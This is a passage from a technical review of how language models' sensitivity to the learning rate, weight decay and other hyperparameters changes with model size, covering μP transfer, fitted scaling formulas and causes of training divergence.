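However, the share of runs that the researchers used to fit the quadratic grew greatly during training in the large models. The share was 12% both for the 268-million-parameter model an eighth of the way through its run and for the 34-million-parameter model at the end of its run. Both had then trained on about 1.07 billion tokens, with 256 to 16,384 updates depending on the batch size. After the same amount of text, the share was 25% for the 67-million-parameter model and 15% for the 134-million-parameter one, so it did not rise steadily with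 size. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the shares themselves and used the same set of shares for the two largest models. An easy test would be to compare the full distributions of losses at matched checkpoints. If the larger models still had more configurations near their best loss, the number of updates could not be the only cause.

### Convergence with width

As a network's width grows toward infinity under μP, the network approaches a definite limit in which it still learns new internal features. Its loss, as a function of the hyperparameters, approaches a fixed curve, so two very wide networks should respond to a poor setting in almost the same way.

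Experiments partly support this. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), image classifiers of practical widths had nearly identical loss curves on a simple task. Language models of different widths matched early in training, but the narrow ones later diverged from the wide ones. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) found that final loss depended on learning rate in a similar way across widths in small vision networks. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. Under μP, sharpness followed nearly the same path during training at every width, while under another parametrization it fell as networks got wider.

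However, convergence predicts that sensitivity levels off rather than continuing to fall. In the theory Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) present in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, both the best hyperparameters and the sensitivity around them become independent of width. They assume that the loss of an infinitely wide network still rises away from its best configuration. Otherwise, the loss could be flat around that configuration, and careful tuning would not matter for very wide models. The prediction agrees with Filatov and colleagues' results under μP, but it doesn't explain why sensitivity would fall.

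Convergence better explains why settings tuned on one model work nearly as well on a wider one. If the best learning rate of a small model is slightly off for a very wide one, the penalty grows with the square of the error, because the loss is bowl-shaped near the best learning rate. Suppose that the error in the learning rate and the small model's loss gap to an infinitely wide model both shrink in proportion to 1/width. Quadrupling the small model's width then cuts its loss gap to a quarter and the penalty for reusing its learning rate to a sixteenth. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer "fast" when the penalty vanishes faster than the loss gap, as it does here.

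To find out why hyperparameter transfer is fast in practice, researchers split the loss reduction in Llama-style models into two parts: the reduction from the few directions in each layer along which the updates lowered the loss most, and the reduction from all the other directions. The few top directions accounted for most of the reduction, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The contribution from the other directions grew with width, especially late in training. The researchers conjecture that the top directions mostly determine the best learning rate, so narrow and wide models work best at similar rates even though the wide ones reach a lower loss.

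Fast transfer isn't guaranteed even under μP. When Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a synthetic task, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the previous best rate was clearly poor for wider networks. The theory also mostly covers networks that get wider while the length of training stays fixed, but larger language models usually train for longer. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), theorists have only a limited understanding of what happens when width and training length both increase.

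Lourie and colleagues used the standard parametrization, so these results do not apply directly to their search. Repeating the search under μP, with the same range of update counts at every size, would test the convergence explanation. The share of good configurations should level off as the models get wider if that explanation is right, and some other mechanism would have to be responsible if it kept rising instead.

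### Correction during training

Training can also compensate for a bad learning rate by changing the size of the weights. A normalization layer rescales the vectors that reach it, so multiplying all the weights of the preceding layer by a constant often leaves the network's output unchanged. The effect of an update then depends on its size relative to the weights. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) uses this relative size to explain how weight decay and the learning rate interact.

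The effect is easiest to see in a simple model where successive updates point in unrelated directions. Each update moves a weight by about η, the learning rate, so it adds about η² to the average squared weight. Weight decay of strength w multiplies each weight by 1 − ηw, which removes about 2ηw times the average squared weight. These changes balance when the average squared weight is η/(2w), and the size of an update relative to the weight's typical size is then √(2ηw). A learning rate four times too high therefore makes the relative update only twice too large.

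Without weight decay, the correction is even stronger. The weights keep growing, and after t updates a typical weight is about η√t. The relative update is then about η/(η√t) = 1/√t, which does not depend on the learning rate. When Kosson and colleagues trained Llama models without weight decay, the peak learning rate had little effect on relative updates late in training. They suggest that this is why the loss also seemed less sensitive to the learning rate in these runs, although the best loss was slightly worse than with weight decay.

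The correction takes time because the updates first have to outgrow the initial weights. At a learning rate of 0.001, the middle of Lourie and colleagues' range, and with initial weights of typical size 1/√width, it takes about 15,600 updates at a width of 64 and about 980 at a width of 1,024. They trained their smallest model for at most 2,048 updates and their largest for at least 2,048. By this estimate, the correction would happen in every run of the largest model and in no run of the smallest at that learning rate. It probably takes fewer updates in practice, since Kosson and colleagues found that models approach the balance sooner than the simple model predicts.

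The correction that comes from changes in the size of the weights depends heavily on the number of updates. Researchers could separate its effect from that of the number of updates by holding the size of the weights fixed during training, which removes the correction without changing the number of updates. If long runs were still less sensitive, the correction would not be needed to explain the trend. Even when the correction works, it may come too late, because large relative updates early in training can do lasting damage.

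Training can also adjust to the learning rate through the curvature of the loss. In full-dataset training, sharpness typically rises only as far as the edge of stability, a limit that is lower when the learning rate is higher. A high rate therefore keeps training in flatter regions, where larger steps are safe. If this happens over a wide range of learning rates, the exact choice matters less.

Most earlier measurements of this effect came from small image models. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested for it at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current weights and simulated further training at learning rates near the actual one. The critical learning rate is the lowest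 one at which the simulated weights diverge. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times, so training was close to the edge of stability.

The loss also curved slightly downwards in some directions, which makes the simulation with the approximation diverge at any learning rate, so Cai and colleagues added a term to cancel this curvature before looking for the edge. They found negative curvature in runs of every kind, though after warmup it was at most a tenth as large as the strongest positive curvature. The real training stayed stable despite it. The approximation is quadratic in the weights, so its failures are not evidence for or against the loss being bowl-shaped as a function of the hyperparameters.

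Training was at the edge at many checkpoints and across model sizes, but not always. One small model trained near the edge for much of the constant-rate phase with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences. With batches of 256, the simulations after the early phase stayed stable at every learning rate tested. Lowering the learning rate could also move training away from the edge, and after a large enough drop it did not return.

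The adjustment also has limits. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, far above the best range, the critical rate was only about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was higher. Curvature had not adapted enough to compensate for the high learning rate.

The edge appeared in both small and large models, so its presence alone can't explain why larger ones are less sensitive. It would explain the trend if training could adjust to a wider range of learning rates in larger models. A learning rate can also carry over between sizes without training staying at the edge. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, sharpness gradually moved away from the edge as networks got deeper, yet the best learning rate stayed the same.

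## How the best learning rate changes with model size

The best learning rate usually falls as models grow and train on more text. The loss is almost flat near the best rate, so a small error in the rate raises the loss only slightly. People often confuse these two facts. A rate copied from a small model may work acceptably on a larger one even though the best rate has moved.

### How far the best rate moves

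Porian and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.013 for their smallest model, with 5 million parameters, and 0.0024 for their largest, with 901 million. They also raised the batch size from 20 sequences to 640. Over this 174-fold increase in model size, the learning rate fell 5.4-fold, or roughly as model size to the power −0.33. They extrapolated the settings for the largest model from their sweep, then checked the prediction at that size.

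Model size, batch size and the amount of text all changed together in those runs. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the amount of text by holding the batch at about 0.5 million tokens and training models of 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters in more than 250 runs. At every model size, the best learning rate was lower for longer training. For the 50-million-parameter model, it fell from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.00021 at 400 billion.

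This decline was regular enough to predict. For the same model, a power law fitted to runs of 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens gave the best learning rates for runs of 200 to 800 billion tokens to within about 15%. The best rate for 100 billion tokens would have been more than three times too high for 800 billion.

The table compares four fitted formulas for the best learning rate, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last column, calculated from the exponents, shows how much the best rate falls when N and D both grow tenfold.

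| Source | Batch size | Best learning rate is proportional to | Fall per tenfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Porian and colleagues | Grows with model size | N^−0.36 (at 20 tokens per parameter) | 2.3-fold |
| Li and colleagues | Grows with text | N^−0.71 × D^0.31 | 2.5-fold |
| Bjorck and colleagues | Fixed at 0.5 million tokens | N^−0.23 × D^−0.32 | 3.5-fold |
| *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* | Fixed at 4 million tokens | N^−0.22 × D^−0.35 | 3.7-fold |

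The rate falls more slowly in the two studies where the batch grows, because less noisy gradients allow larger steps.

In Li and colleagues' formula, the best learning rate rises with the amount of training text, D, whereas Bjorck and colleagues found that it clearly falls at a fixed batch size. Li and colleagues also increase the batch size with D, which explains part of the disagreement but probably not all of it. If the best rate grows with the square root of the batch size, as theory suggests, the larger batches account for a rise of about D^0.29. That is nearly all of the rise in their formula, so at a fixed batch size more text would have almost no effect, rather than lowering the best rate.

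The end of the learning-rate schedule may explain some of the remaining difference. Bjorck and colleagues ended each run at a tenth of the peak rate, so a higher peak meant a higher final rate. Li and colleagues ended every run at 0.00001. When Li and colleagues instead ended at a tenth of the peak, for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens, the best peak rate was lower. They did not test whether this shift grows with the length of the run.

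A single power law may also not fit all model sizes. Bjorck and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell much faster with the amount of training text in their two smallest models than in the larger ones, with exponents of −0.70 at 50 million parameters and −0.65 at 125 million. They therefore recommend their joint formula only for models with at least 760 million parameters.

*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the power law on models of 22 to 707 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens with a fixed batch size. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the best learning rate curved above that line for larger models and longer runs. Extending a line fitted to small runs therefore gave learning rates that were too low.

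Most of this curvature disappeared when they plotted the effective learning rate, which is how far each update turns the weights relative to their size. They attribute the curvature to the time the weights take to reach a steady size. This takes longer at a low learning rate, so a long run does best with a rate somewhat above the power law. They tested rates a factor of two apart and interpolated to estimate the best one, so individual estimates are rough, but the curvature appeared both across model sizes and across amounts of text.

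### Why a near miss costs little

For the learning rate alone, the loss bowl of the noisy quadratic model is a parabola with no slope at the best rate η*. Close to η*, the excess loss is approximately

excess loss ≈ c × (log₂(η/η*))²

where c is the cost in nats of an error by a factor of two. The excess loss is second-order in the error, which means that halving the error in log learning rate cuts the cost to a quarter. Researchers use the logarithm because a rate half as large as the best one and a rate twice as large then count as equal errors.

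Bjorck and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Its loss was 2.9404 at a learning rate of 0.00015, 2.9199 at 0.0003 and 2.9136 at 0.0006. The parabola through these points has its minimum at a learning rate of 0.00058, and its c is 0.0070 nats.

| Error in the learning rate | Excess loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% too high | 0.0001 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.007 |
| Factor of 4 | 0.028 |
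| Factor of 5.4 | 0.042 |

Doubling or halving the learning rate raises the loss by only about 0.24%. The last row of the table covers an error as large as the gap between the best rates for Porian and colleagues' smallest and largest models, and that error raises the loss six times as much. The change in the best rate therefore matters over a wide range of model sizes, even though the loss curve is flat near its minimum. The table is only an illustration, because a smaller model could have a different c.

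The flat loss curve also makes the best rate hard to find. Bjorck and colleagues repeated the three runs with two other random seeds, and losses at the same learning rate differed by up to 0.0028 nats. On this parabola, a rate about 55% too high raises the loss by the same amount. Comparing two runs directly therefore cannot reliably show which of two nearby rates is better.

Fitting a curve to the losses at widely spaced learning rates works better. Suppose a researcher tests the best rate, half of it and twice it, and each loss has seed noise of 0.002 nats, the figure Porian and colleagues estimated. With c = 0.007, the fitted minimum would typically be off by about 7%, and using that rate would raise the loss by less than 0.0001 nats. If the three rates were only 10% apart, the same noise would typically shift the fitted minimum by a factor of about 1.7.

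*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (March 2026) ran sweeps of eight learning rates on a 208-million-parameter model, then estimated the best loss and the best learning rate from subsets of those rates. The estimates of the best loss were 50 to 140 times more stable than those of the best learning rate, measured by relative error.

Sweeping five learning rates gave an error of at most 4.1% in the best rate and a corresponding error of about 0.001 nats in the loss. The smallest difference between architectures that the researchers acted on was about 0.006 nats, so five rates were enough for their comparisons.

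The ratio of 50 to 140 somewhat overstates the contrast because it divides the error in the loss by the whole loss, including the irreducible part. It would be smaller relative to the reducible loss alone. The study also used a specialised optimizer, MuonH, which holds the size of each weight matrix fixed. The comparison assumes that a parabola fits well.

The flatness of the loss near its minimum helps explain why the published formulas that Li and colleagues compared could disagree and still come within 1% of the best loss. For their model with 1 billion parameters, Porian and colleagues' formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0021, while one from the company DeepSeek gives about 0.0008, at similar batch sizes of 1.6 and 1.8 million tokens. The loss was 0.37% above the best on the grid with the first formula and 0.93% above it with the second.

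A small difference in loss can still be expensive in a large run. In Yang and colleagues' largest model, which had 707 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, one extrapolation gave a learning rate roughly half the best one. This raised the loss by 0.0066 nats, and they calculated that making up the difference would have taken 17% more compute. An academic group training a small model could ignore the extra compute, but a company might not on a run that takes months.

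Bjorck and colleagues argue that Meta made such an error with its first Llama models. From shorter runs, they estimated that the best learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens was 0.000115, while Meta used 0.0003. They estimated that this raised the loss by at most 0.027 nats. The true increase may be smaller because they measured how loss varies with the learning rate at 100 billion tokens, and it varies less in longer runs.

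The parabola also describes only runs near the best learning rate. Bjorck and colleagues had two runs diverge at the highest rates and excluded them from the fits. Setting the rate too high can therefore raise the loss far more than the formula predicts.

### How μP keeps the best rate in place

Under μP, the developer tunes a single base learning rate on a small model, then uses fixed rules to convert it into a learning rate for each part of a wider model.

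The rules for scaling the learning rate with model size depend on how the optimizer works. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each step moves every weight by about the learning rate η, however large the gradient is.

A hidden matrix turns one vector of width n into another, and each output entry is a sum of n products of a weight and an input entry. An update tends to move all n weights in directions that change this sum the same way, so with learning rate η the output entry changes by about n × η. Doubling the width at the same η doubles this change, so η must be proportional to 1/n to keep the change constant.

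Each token selects its own embedding vector from a table. An update changes each entry of this vector by about η at any width, so the embedding's learning rate can stay the same. The output head sums n products for every score, so its learning rate must fall with width, like that of a hidden matrix.

The initial weights need separate rules. Because they are random, their products with the inputs partly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of the width n. Hidden weights therefore start smaller by a factor of √n. The head's weights start smaller by a factor of n, so the initial random scores shrink as the model gets wider.

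The table gives the rules for a model m times as wide as the one used for tuning. The last column shows an example with a base learning rate of 0.004 and a model eight times as wide.

| Part of the network | Initial weight size | Learning rate | Rate at eight times the width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.004 |
| Biases and normalization weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.004 |
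| Hidden matrices | Divided by √m | Divided by m | 0.0005 |
| Output head | Divided by m | Divided by m | 0.0005 |

The weight decay of the hidden matrices and the head must be m times larger, because their lower learning rate would otherwise weaken its effect.

Some implementations leave the head's learning rate and initial weights unchanged and instead divide its output by m. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) explain that the two versions are equivalent under Adam if ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, is adjusted to match. They chose the version that doesn't divide the output because it works with a memory-saving method for computing the loss.

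Under these rules, an update changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width, so the best base learning rate stays the same. In the standard parametrization, all layers share one learning rate, and the hidden matrices need a lower rate as they get wider. This is one reason the best shared rate falls with model size.

The best learning rate stays only approximately the same across model sizes, and it shifts more for very small models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the best rate at several model sizes and used each to train a model with 483 million parameters. The rate from a 58-million-parameter model gave slightly higher loss than the larger model's own best rate. Rates from models with 136 million parameters or more gave almost the same loss as the best one. Neighbouring rates in their grid were up to about three times apart, so the experiment would have missed smaller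 shifts.

### Depth, batch size and training length

The original μP rules cover only width. Bjorck and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model under μP for 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens, and the best learning rate still fell as the runs got longer. Researchers have since added rules for depth, batch size and training duration.

Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running vector, so with more blocks, each training update changes the final vector more. For a model m times as deep, the extended rules multiply each block's output by m^−α and the hidden learning rate by m^(α−1), where α is between ½ and 1. When the depth quadruples, the rules halve both the outputs and the rate if α is ½, or quarter the outputs and leave the rate unchanged if α is 1.

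Without a depth rule, the best learning rate changes with model size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, it fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as models grew from 8 to 24 layers and width increased with depth. With a depth rule, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. Earlier work had reported that α = ½ transferred poorly, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that both α = ½ and α = 1 worked.

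The rule for batch size treats the updates as a random walk, because small-batch gradients are mostly noise. As in the earlier calculation of weight growth, k updates then move a weight by about η√k. If the batch becomes four times larger, the same text gives a quarter as many updates, so the learning rate η must double to keep the distance constant. The best learning rate therefore grows with the square root of the batch size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the same rule for weight decay. The 2026 study with MuonH measured an exponent of 0.56 for the learning rate, close to the predicted 0.5.

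The same argument applies to longer training. Four times as much text at the same batch size gives four times as many updates, so the learning rate should halve, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best rate followed this rule closely, but others measured different exponents. Bjorck and colleagues found about −0.32 for models with at least 760 million parameters and about −0.7 for their smallest models. The study with MuonH also found about −0.32. The predicted −0.5 lies between these values, so it is a reasonable guide but not an established law.

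Together, the two rules make the best learning rate depend only on the number of updates. In Porian and colleagues' settings, the number of updates grew from about 2,500 for the smallest model to 13,700 for the largest, a 5.4-fold increase. The rules predict that this would lower the best rate 2.3-fold. The best rate actually fell 5.4-fold, so width and depth would have to account for the remaining 2.3-fold drop.

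Under the combined rule, the learning rate should also stay the same if the batch grows in proportion to the amount of training text. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained on more text by enlarging the batch, the best rate barely moved. They expect the rule to fail at very large batches, where the steps become too coarse for the random-walk argument. They used the cosine schedule in all of these tests, and other schedules might need a different rule.

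### Fitting a formula or transferring a setting

To choose a large model's learning rate, developers can fit a formula to the best rates of several small models, or tune one small model and transfer its settings with μP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* compares these methods on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

For the formula, the researchers tried seven learning rates on models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on about 120 billion tokens. For the transfer, they tuned the learning rate and the initial weights of a model with 2 billion parameters. They then used each method to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the models trained with the formula's rate scored higher on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese.

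This is evidence against relying on μP alone in large runs, but it does not show which rule failed, because the transfer combined rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length. The researchers also started from only one small model. At 4 billion parameters they changed only the width and the amount of text, so the depth rule cannot have caused the weaker result there.

The study also tested separately tuned learning rates for the embedding, the output head, the hidden weights and the router, which chooses the experts for each token. The loss was no better than with one well-chosen rate for the whole model.

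Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the opposite in a broader search. They tuned 79 settings for different parts of a 50-million-parameter model, including learning rates, weight decay and initial weight sizes. With the best settings shared across all parts, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss as with the separately tuned settings. When they transferred the tuned settings to a 7.2-billion-parameter model, the speed-up shrank to 1.32 times. The first study used larger models and changed only learning rates, so both results could be right.

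The search on the 50-million-parameter model took up to 5,000 training runs, which is practical only with a small model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not know whether the advantage shrinks because transfer is imperfect or because larger models gain less from separate settings.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest a third method, training the full-size model on less text and extrapolating to the full run. With a sweep budget of 13% of the compute of one full run, extrapolating the ordinary learning rate led to the 17% compute penalty described above. Extrapolating the effective learning rate instead cut the penalty to 1.2%. A budget of about 21% also let them extrapolate from smaller models trained on all the text. With the effective rate, this gave a penalty of 2.2%, compared with 1.3% for the full-size model on less text.

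### Which hyperparameters matter most

In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a grid of 216 configurations that varied the learning rate, weight decay, batch size, warmup and cooldown (the learning-rate decay). They then used functional analysis of variance to rank these hyperparameters by how much of the variation in loss each one explained.

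The learning rate mattered most in every experiment. The shape of the schedule came next, with cooldown mattering more than warmup, and weight decay had almost no effect. This ranking is consistent with Lourie and colleagues' estimate that only one or two directions in hyperparameter space matter.

However, the networks were not language models. They had 0.1 to 3.5 million parameters and no attention, and they were trained on a synthetic task of predicting a number from a list of inputs. The ranking also depends on the ranges in the grid. The learning rate varied almost sevenfold, while warmup varied only from 1% to 5% of the run, so the grid did not include the much longer warmups that can severely impair a small model's training.

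Weight decay may matter more in other settings. Mallik and colleagues attribute its small effect to the size of their networks. When the MuonH study trained a 208-million-parameter language model with a related optimizer, Muon, a weight decay four times the best value raised the loss by 0.021 nats, three times as much as a learning rate off by a factor of two did in the worked example above.

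## When larger models become harder to tune

In several experiments between 2023 and 2026, unlike in Lourie and colleagues' random search, larger models lost more performance when the learning rate was wrong, diverged at lower learning rates, or had fewer good configurations. Much of the disagreement depends on how researchers count failed runs and how much fresh text the larger models had.

### A score that rose with model size

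Wortsman and colleagues wanted to reproduce in small models the training failures that other teams had seen only in very large ones. They trained each model at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Their sensitivity score, the average excess loss across those rates with the loss of failed runs capped, rose consistently with parameter count.

Every model trained on about 13 billion tokens, in 100,000 updates of 256 sequences. This gave a model of 2.4 million parameters about 5,500 tokens per parameter, and one of 1.2 billion about 11 (these parameter counts exclude the embedding and output head). This fits Porian and colleagues' conjecture that the small models had enough text to converge over a wide range of learning rates. Lourie and colleagues instead gave every model 32 tokens per parameter.

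Wortsman and colleagues also halved and doubled the number of updates, and the scores barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that more updates make a model less sensitive to its hyperparameters. But the number of updates varied only fourfold, while the tokens per parameter in the main experiment varied 500-fold.

### Two ways that training fails

The researchers traced failures at high learning rates to two mechanisms, both of which had first turned up in very large models.

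The first is in attention. For each position in the text, the network computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from each position it can attend to. Each dot product is a score called an attention logit. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. If one score is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to a single position, and the network can no longer combine information from several.

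High learning rates make the network's weights larger. Wortsman and colleagues point out that attention scores grow with the square of the weights' size, because queries and keys both grow with the weights. Most other quantities in the network grow only in proportion to the weights. If the weights double, the attention scores quadruple, so they are the first to become too large.

At each learning rate, the largest attention score also rose with model size. Every run in which it passed 10,000 diverged. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged. In a separate test, they forced large scores on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse at scores of around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one that predicts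 each token from the previous one alone. So large scores are harmful regardless of model size.

QK-layernorm remedies the attention failures by rescaling the queries and keys before attention compares them. Without it, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. A model of 1.2 billion parameters that used QK-layernorm trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3, and the technique made sensitivity scores much lower at every size. The scores still rose with model size, so attention failures explain only part of the trend.

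The second mechanism is drift in the output scores, which the model turns into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't limit the scores' overall level. In a model with 2.4 million parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the scores drifted to very negative values near the end of the run and the loss rose. A small penalty on the drift, called z-loss, prevented this. Without weight decay or z-loss, the problem appeared at every model size, so it does less to explain why larger models are more sensitive.

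Wortsman and colleagues also found that Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸ can become too large as models grow. Adam adds this small constant to the number by which it divides each gradient. Gradients shrank as model size and learning rate increased, until they were about as small as ε, which made the updates shrink too. For the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

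### Depth, warmup and noisy text

Adding layers raised the sensitivity score faster than adding width did. One likely reason is that each block adds its output to the running vector, so the vector is larger by the last layer of a deeper network.

Longer warmup lowered the score most for the larger models. Even with QK-layernorm, they were unstable at 0.3 unless the warmup was long. Every model trained for 100,000 updates, so the small ones still had plenty of training left after a long warmup, unlike small models on short runs.

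Models were also less sensitive to their hyperparameters when weight decay was independent of the learning rate. In common software, the learning rate multiplies the weight decay, so raising the learning rate also strengthens the decay. μP kept the best learning rate constant as models grew but did not lower the sensitivity score.

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, supports the finding about depth. The researchers inserted random tokens into clean text and trained each model with 20 seeds, using μP, no QK-layernorm, and the same base learning rate for every model. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 at 10 layers only slightly changed the share of runs that diverged, but increasing the depth from 5 to 35 layers at a fixed width raised it greatly. The 35-layer model, with 2.5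 billion parameters, diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise.

That is 3 runs out of 20, which is weak evidence on its own. But the failure rate also rose with the amount of noise at every size, and when depth and width grew together, larger models failed more often at the same noise level. On clean text, none of the 20 runs diverged at any size, up to 5.2 billion parameters. So at these settings, size alone was not enough to cause failure, but it made failure more likely on noisy text.

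After 1,000 updates, configurations with a high learning rate became unstable when their largest attention score passed about 4,000, while those trained on noisy data became unstable at about 1,800. A learning rate that was safe on cleaner text can therefore cause instability on noisier text.

### Standard models that diverged at lower rates

The October 2026 sweeps by Srivastava and Kanan directly measured the highest learning rate at which training stayed stable, and the table gives the results. Pre-Norm, the baseline described earlier, normalizes each block's input, and Peri-Norm normalizes both the input and the output. LayerRoPE, the method the paper proposes, replaces each layer's separate normalization gains with one shared set, adjusted by a learned function of depth. It also scales what each block adds to the running vector.

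| Parameters | Pre-Norm | Peri-Norm | Pre-Norm with LayerRoPE | Peri-Norm with LayerRoPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58 million | 0.016 | 0.032 | at least 0.128 | at least 0.128 |
| 368 million | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.05 | at least 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0005 | 0.001 | at least 0.008 | at least 0.008 |

Both standard designs diverged at lower and lower rates as they grew. "At least" means the highest rate in the sweep still worked, so the table can't show whether the limit also fell with LayerRoPE. But LayerRoPE cut the sensitivity score by a factor of 3 to 10 in every setting. At 368 million parameters with Pre-Norm, its loss was almost the same at every rate from 0.004 to 0.05.

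The drop in the highest stable learning rate at the largest size is probably exaggerated. The 368-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers, and the larger one is twice as wide. The μP rule for hidden matrices would predict a learning rate about half as high, but the highest stable rate for Pre-Norm fell sixteenfold.

The warmup is a likely cause, because it lasted 6,000 updates for the 368-million-parameter model and only 1,000 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. In the paper's main experiment, the same 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.002, four times the limit in the table. That run warmed up for about 82,000 updates, but the longer warmup may not be the only reason it succeeded. The run also switched to more precise arithmetic for the output scores, which had grown so large that rounding errors destabilized late training.

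The main experiment gives cleaner evidence for the smaller sizes. Srivastava and Kanan trained models of 58 to 554 million parameters on 80 tokens per parameter, with warmup always 10% of the run. The standard designs still diverged at lower learning rates as they grew. The worst was Post-Norm, which normalizes after each block. Its best rate fell from 0.002 to 0.00006, and at 554 million parameters training collapsed at every higher rate. None of the runs used gradient clipping (a cap on the size of the gradient) or weight decay. Many developers use these, and they might have prevented some of the failures.

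Depth can make even a small model very hard to tune. Srivastava and Kanan kept the width at 128 and trained models with 48 to 512 layers. The 512-layer model has only 111 million parameters, but with Post-Norm it diverged at every learning rate they tried.

### Fewer good configurations at 1.43 billion parameters

In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) studied training for languages with little text. They made about 1,000 runs with models of 150 million, 380 million, 600 million and 1.43 billion parameters. The models trained on 200 million tokens of Arabic, repeated up to 100 times. Some trained on Arabic alone, while others also trained on fresh English text in varying proportions.

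At each size, they tried all 25 combinations of five learning rates (0.0001 to 0.01) and five weight decays (0.01 to 3). μP converted these base values for each model's width. The table counts the combinations whose Arabic loss in bilingual training, averaged over the mixing proportions, came close to the best.

| Parameters | Within 5% of the best | Within 10% | Within 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
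| 380 million | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 600 million | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.43 billion | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The good region was wide at the two middle sizes and broke into separate patches at the largest. The counts rose and then fell as models grew, so tolerance didn't decline steadily. The largest model is clearly less tolerant than the 600-million-parameter model, but only slightly less tolerant than the 380-million-parameter one.

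Sensitivity to weight decay changed most. Averaged over the other settings, the worst weight decay gave a loss about 4% above the best at 380 and 600 million parameters and 20% above it at 1.43 billion. Weight decay and learning rate also began to interact. At the smaller sizes, a developer could tune one and then the other, but at the largest, the best weight decay depended on the learning rate, so tuning them one at a time could miss the best pair by several percent.

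The Arabic-only runs show the same reversal, but most of it comes from one configuration. The gap in loss between the best and worst of the 25 configurations fell from 0.96 nats at 150 million parameters to 0.45 and then 0.31 at 600 million, but rose to 0.97 at 1.43 billion. Without that one configuration, the gap at 1.43 billion would be about 0.38 nats, based on the ratios in the paper. Outliers alone don't explain the bilingual result, because after the researchers removed five outlying configurations, the hyperparameters still accounted for a quarter of the variation in loss, down from about a third.

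Three features of the design limit how far the result applies:

- **Scarce text.** The 200 million unique Arabic tokens amount to 1.3 per parameter for the smallest model and 0.14 for the largest. In Arabic-only training with the transferred settings, the smallest model reached its best loss after 69 passes over the text and the largest after 7, because it began to overfit much sooner. Weight decay works against overfitting, so it is no surprise that it mattered more.
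- **A constant learning rate.** The runs had no warmup and no decay. Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models need warmup most at high rates, so this choice could have hurt the 1.43-billion-parameter model in particular.
- **A coarse grid.** Neighbouring learning rates were about three times apart, and there was one run per configuration, so a single unlucky seed could make a good configuration look bad. The best values were often at the edge of the grid, at the highest learning rate or the lowest weight decay, and better ones may lie outside it.

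### Settings transferred from the 150-million-parameter model

Even where the good region had narrowed, a configuration tuned on the smallest model worked well. Jeha and colleagues took the best pair at 150 million parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, and used μP to convert it for the larger models. They compared the results at each size with the best from a full search.

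| Parameters | Extra loss, bilingual training | Extra loss, Arabic only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 380 million | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 600 million | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1.43 billion | 0.5% | 3.1% |

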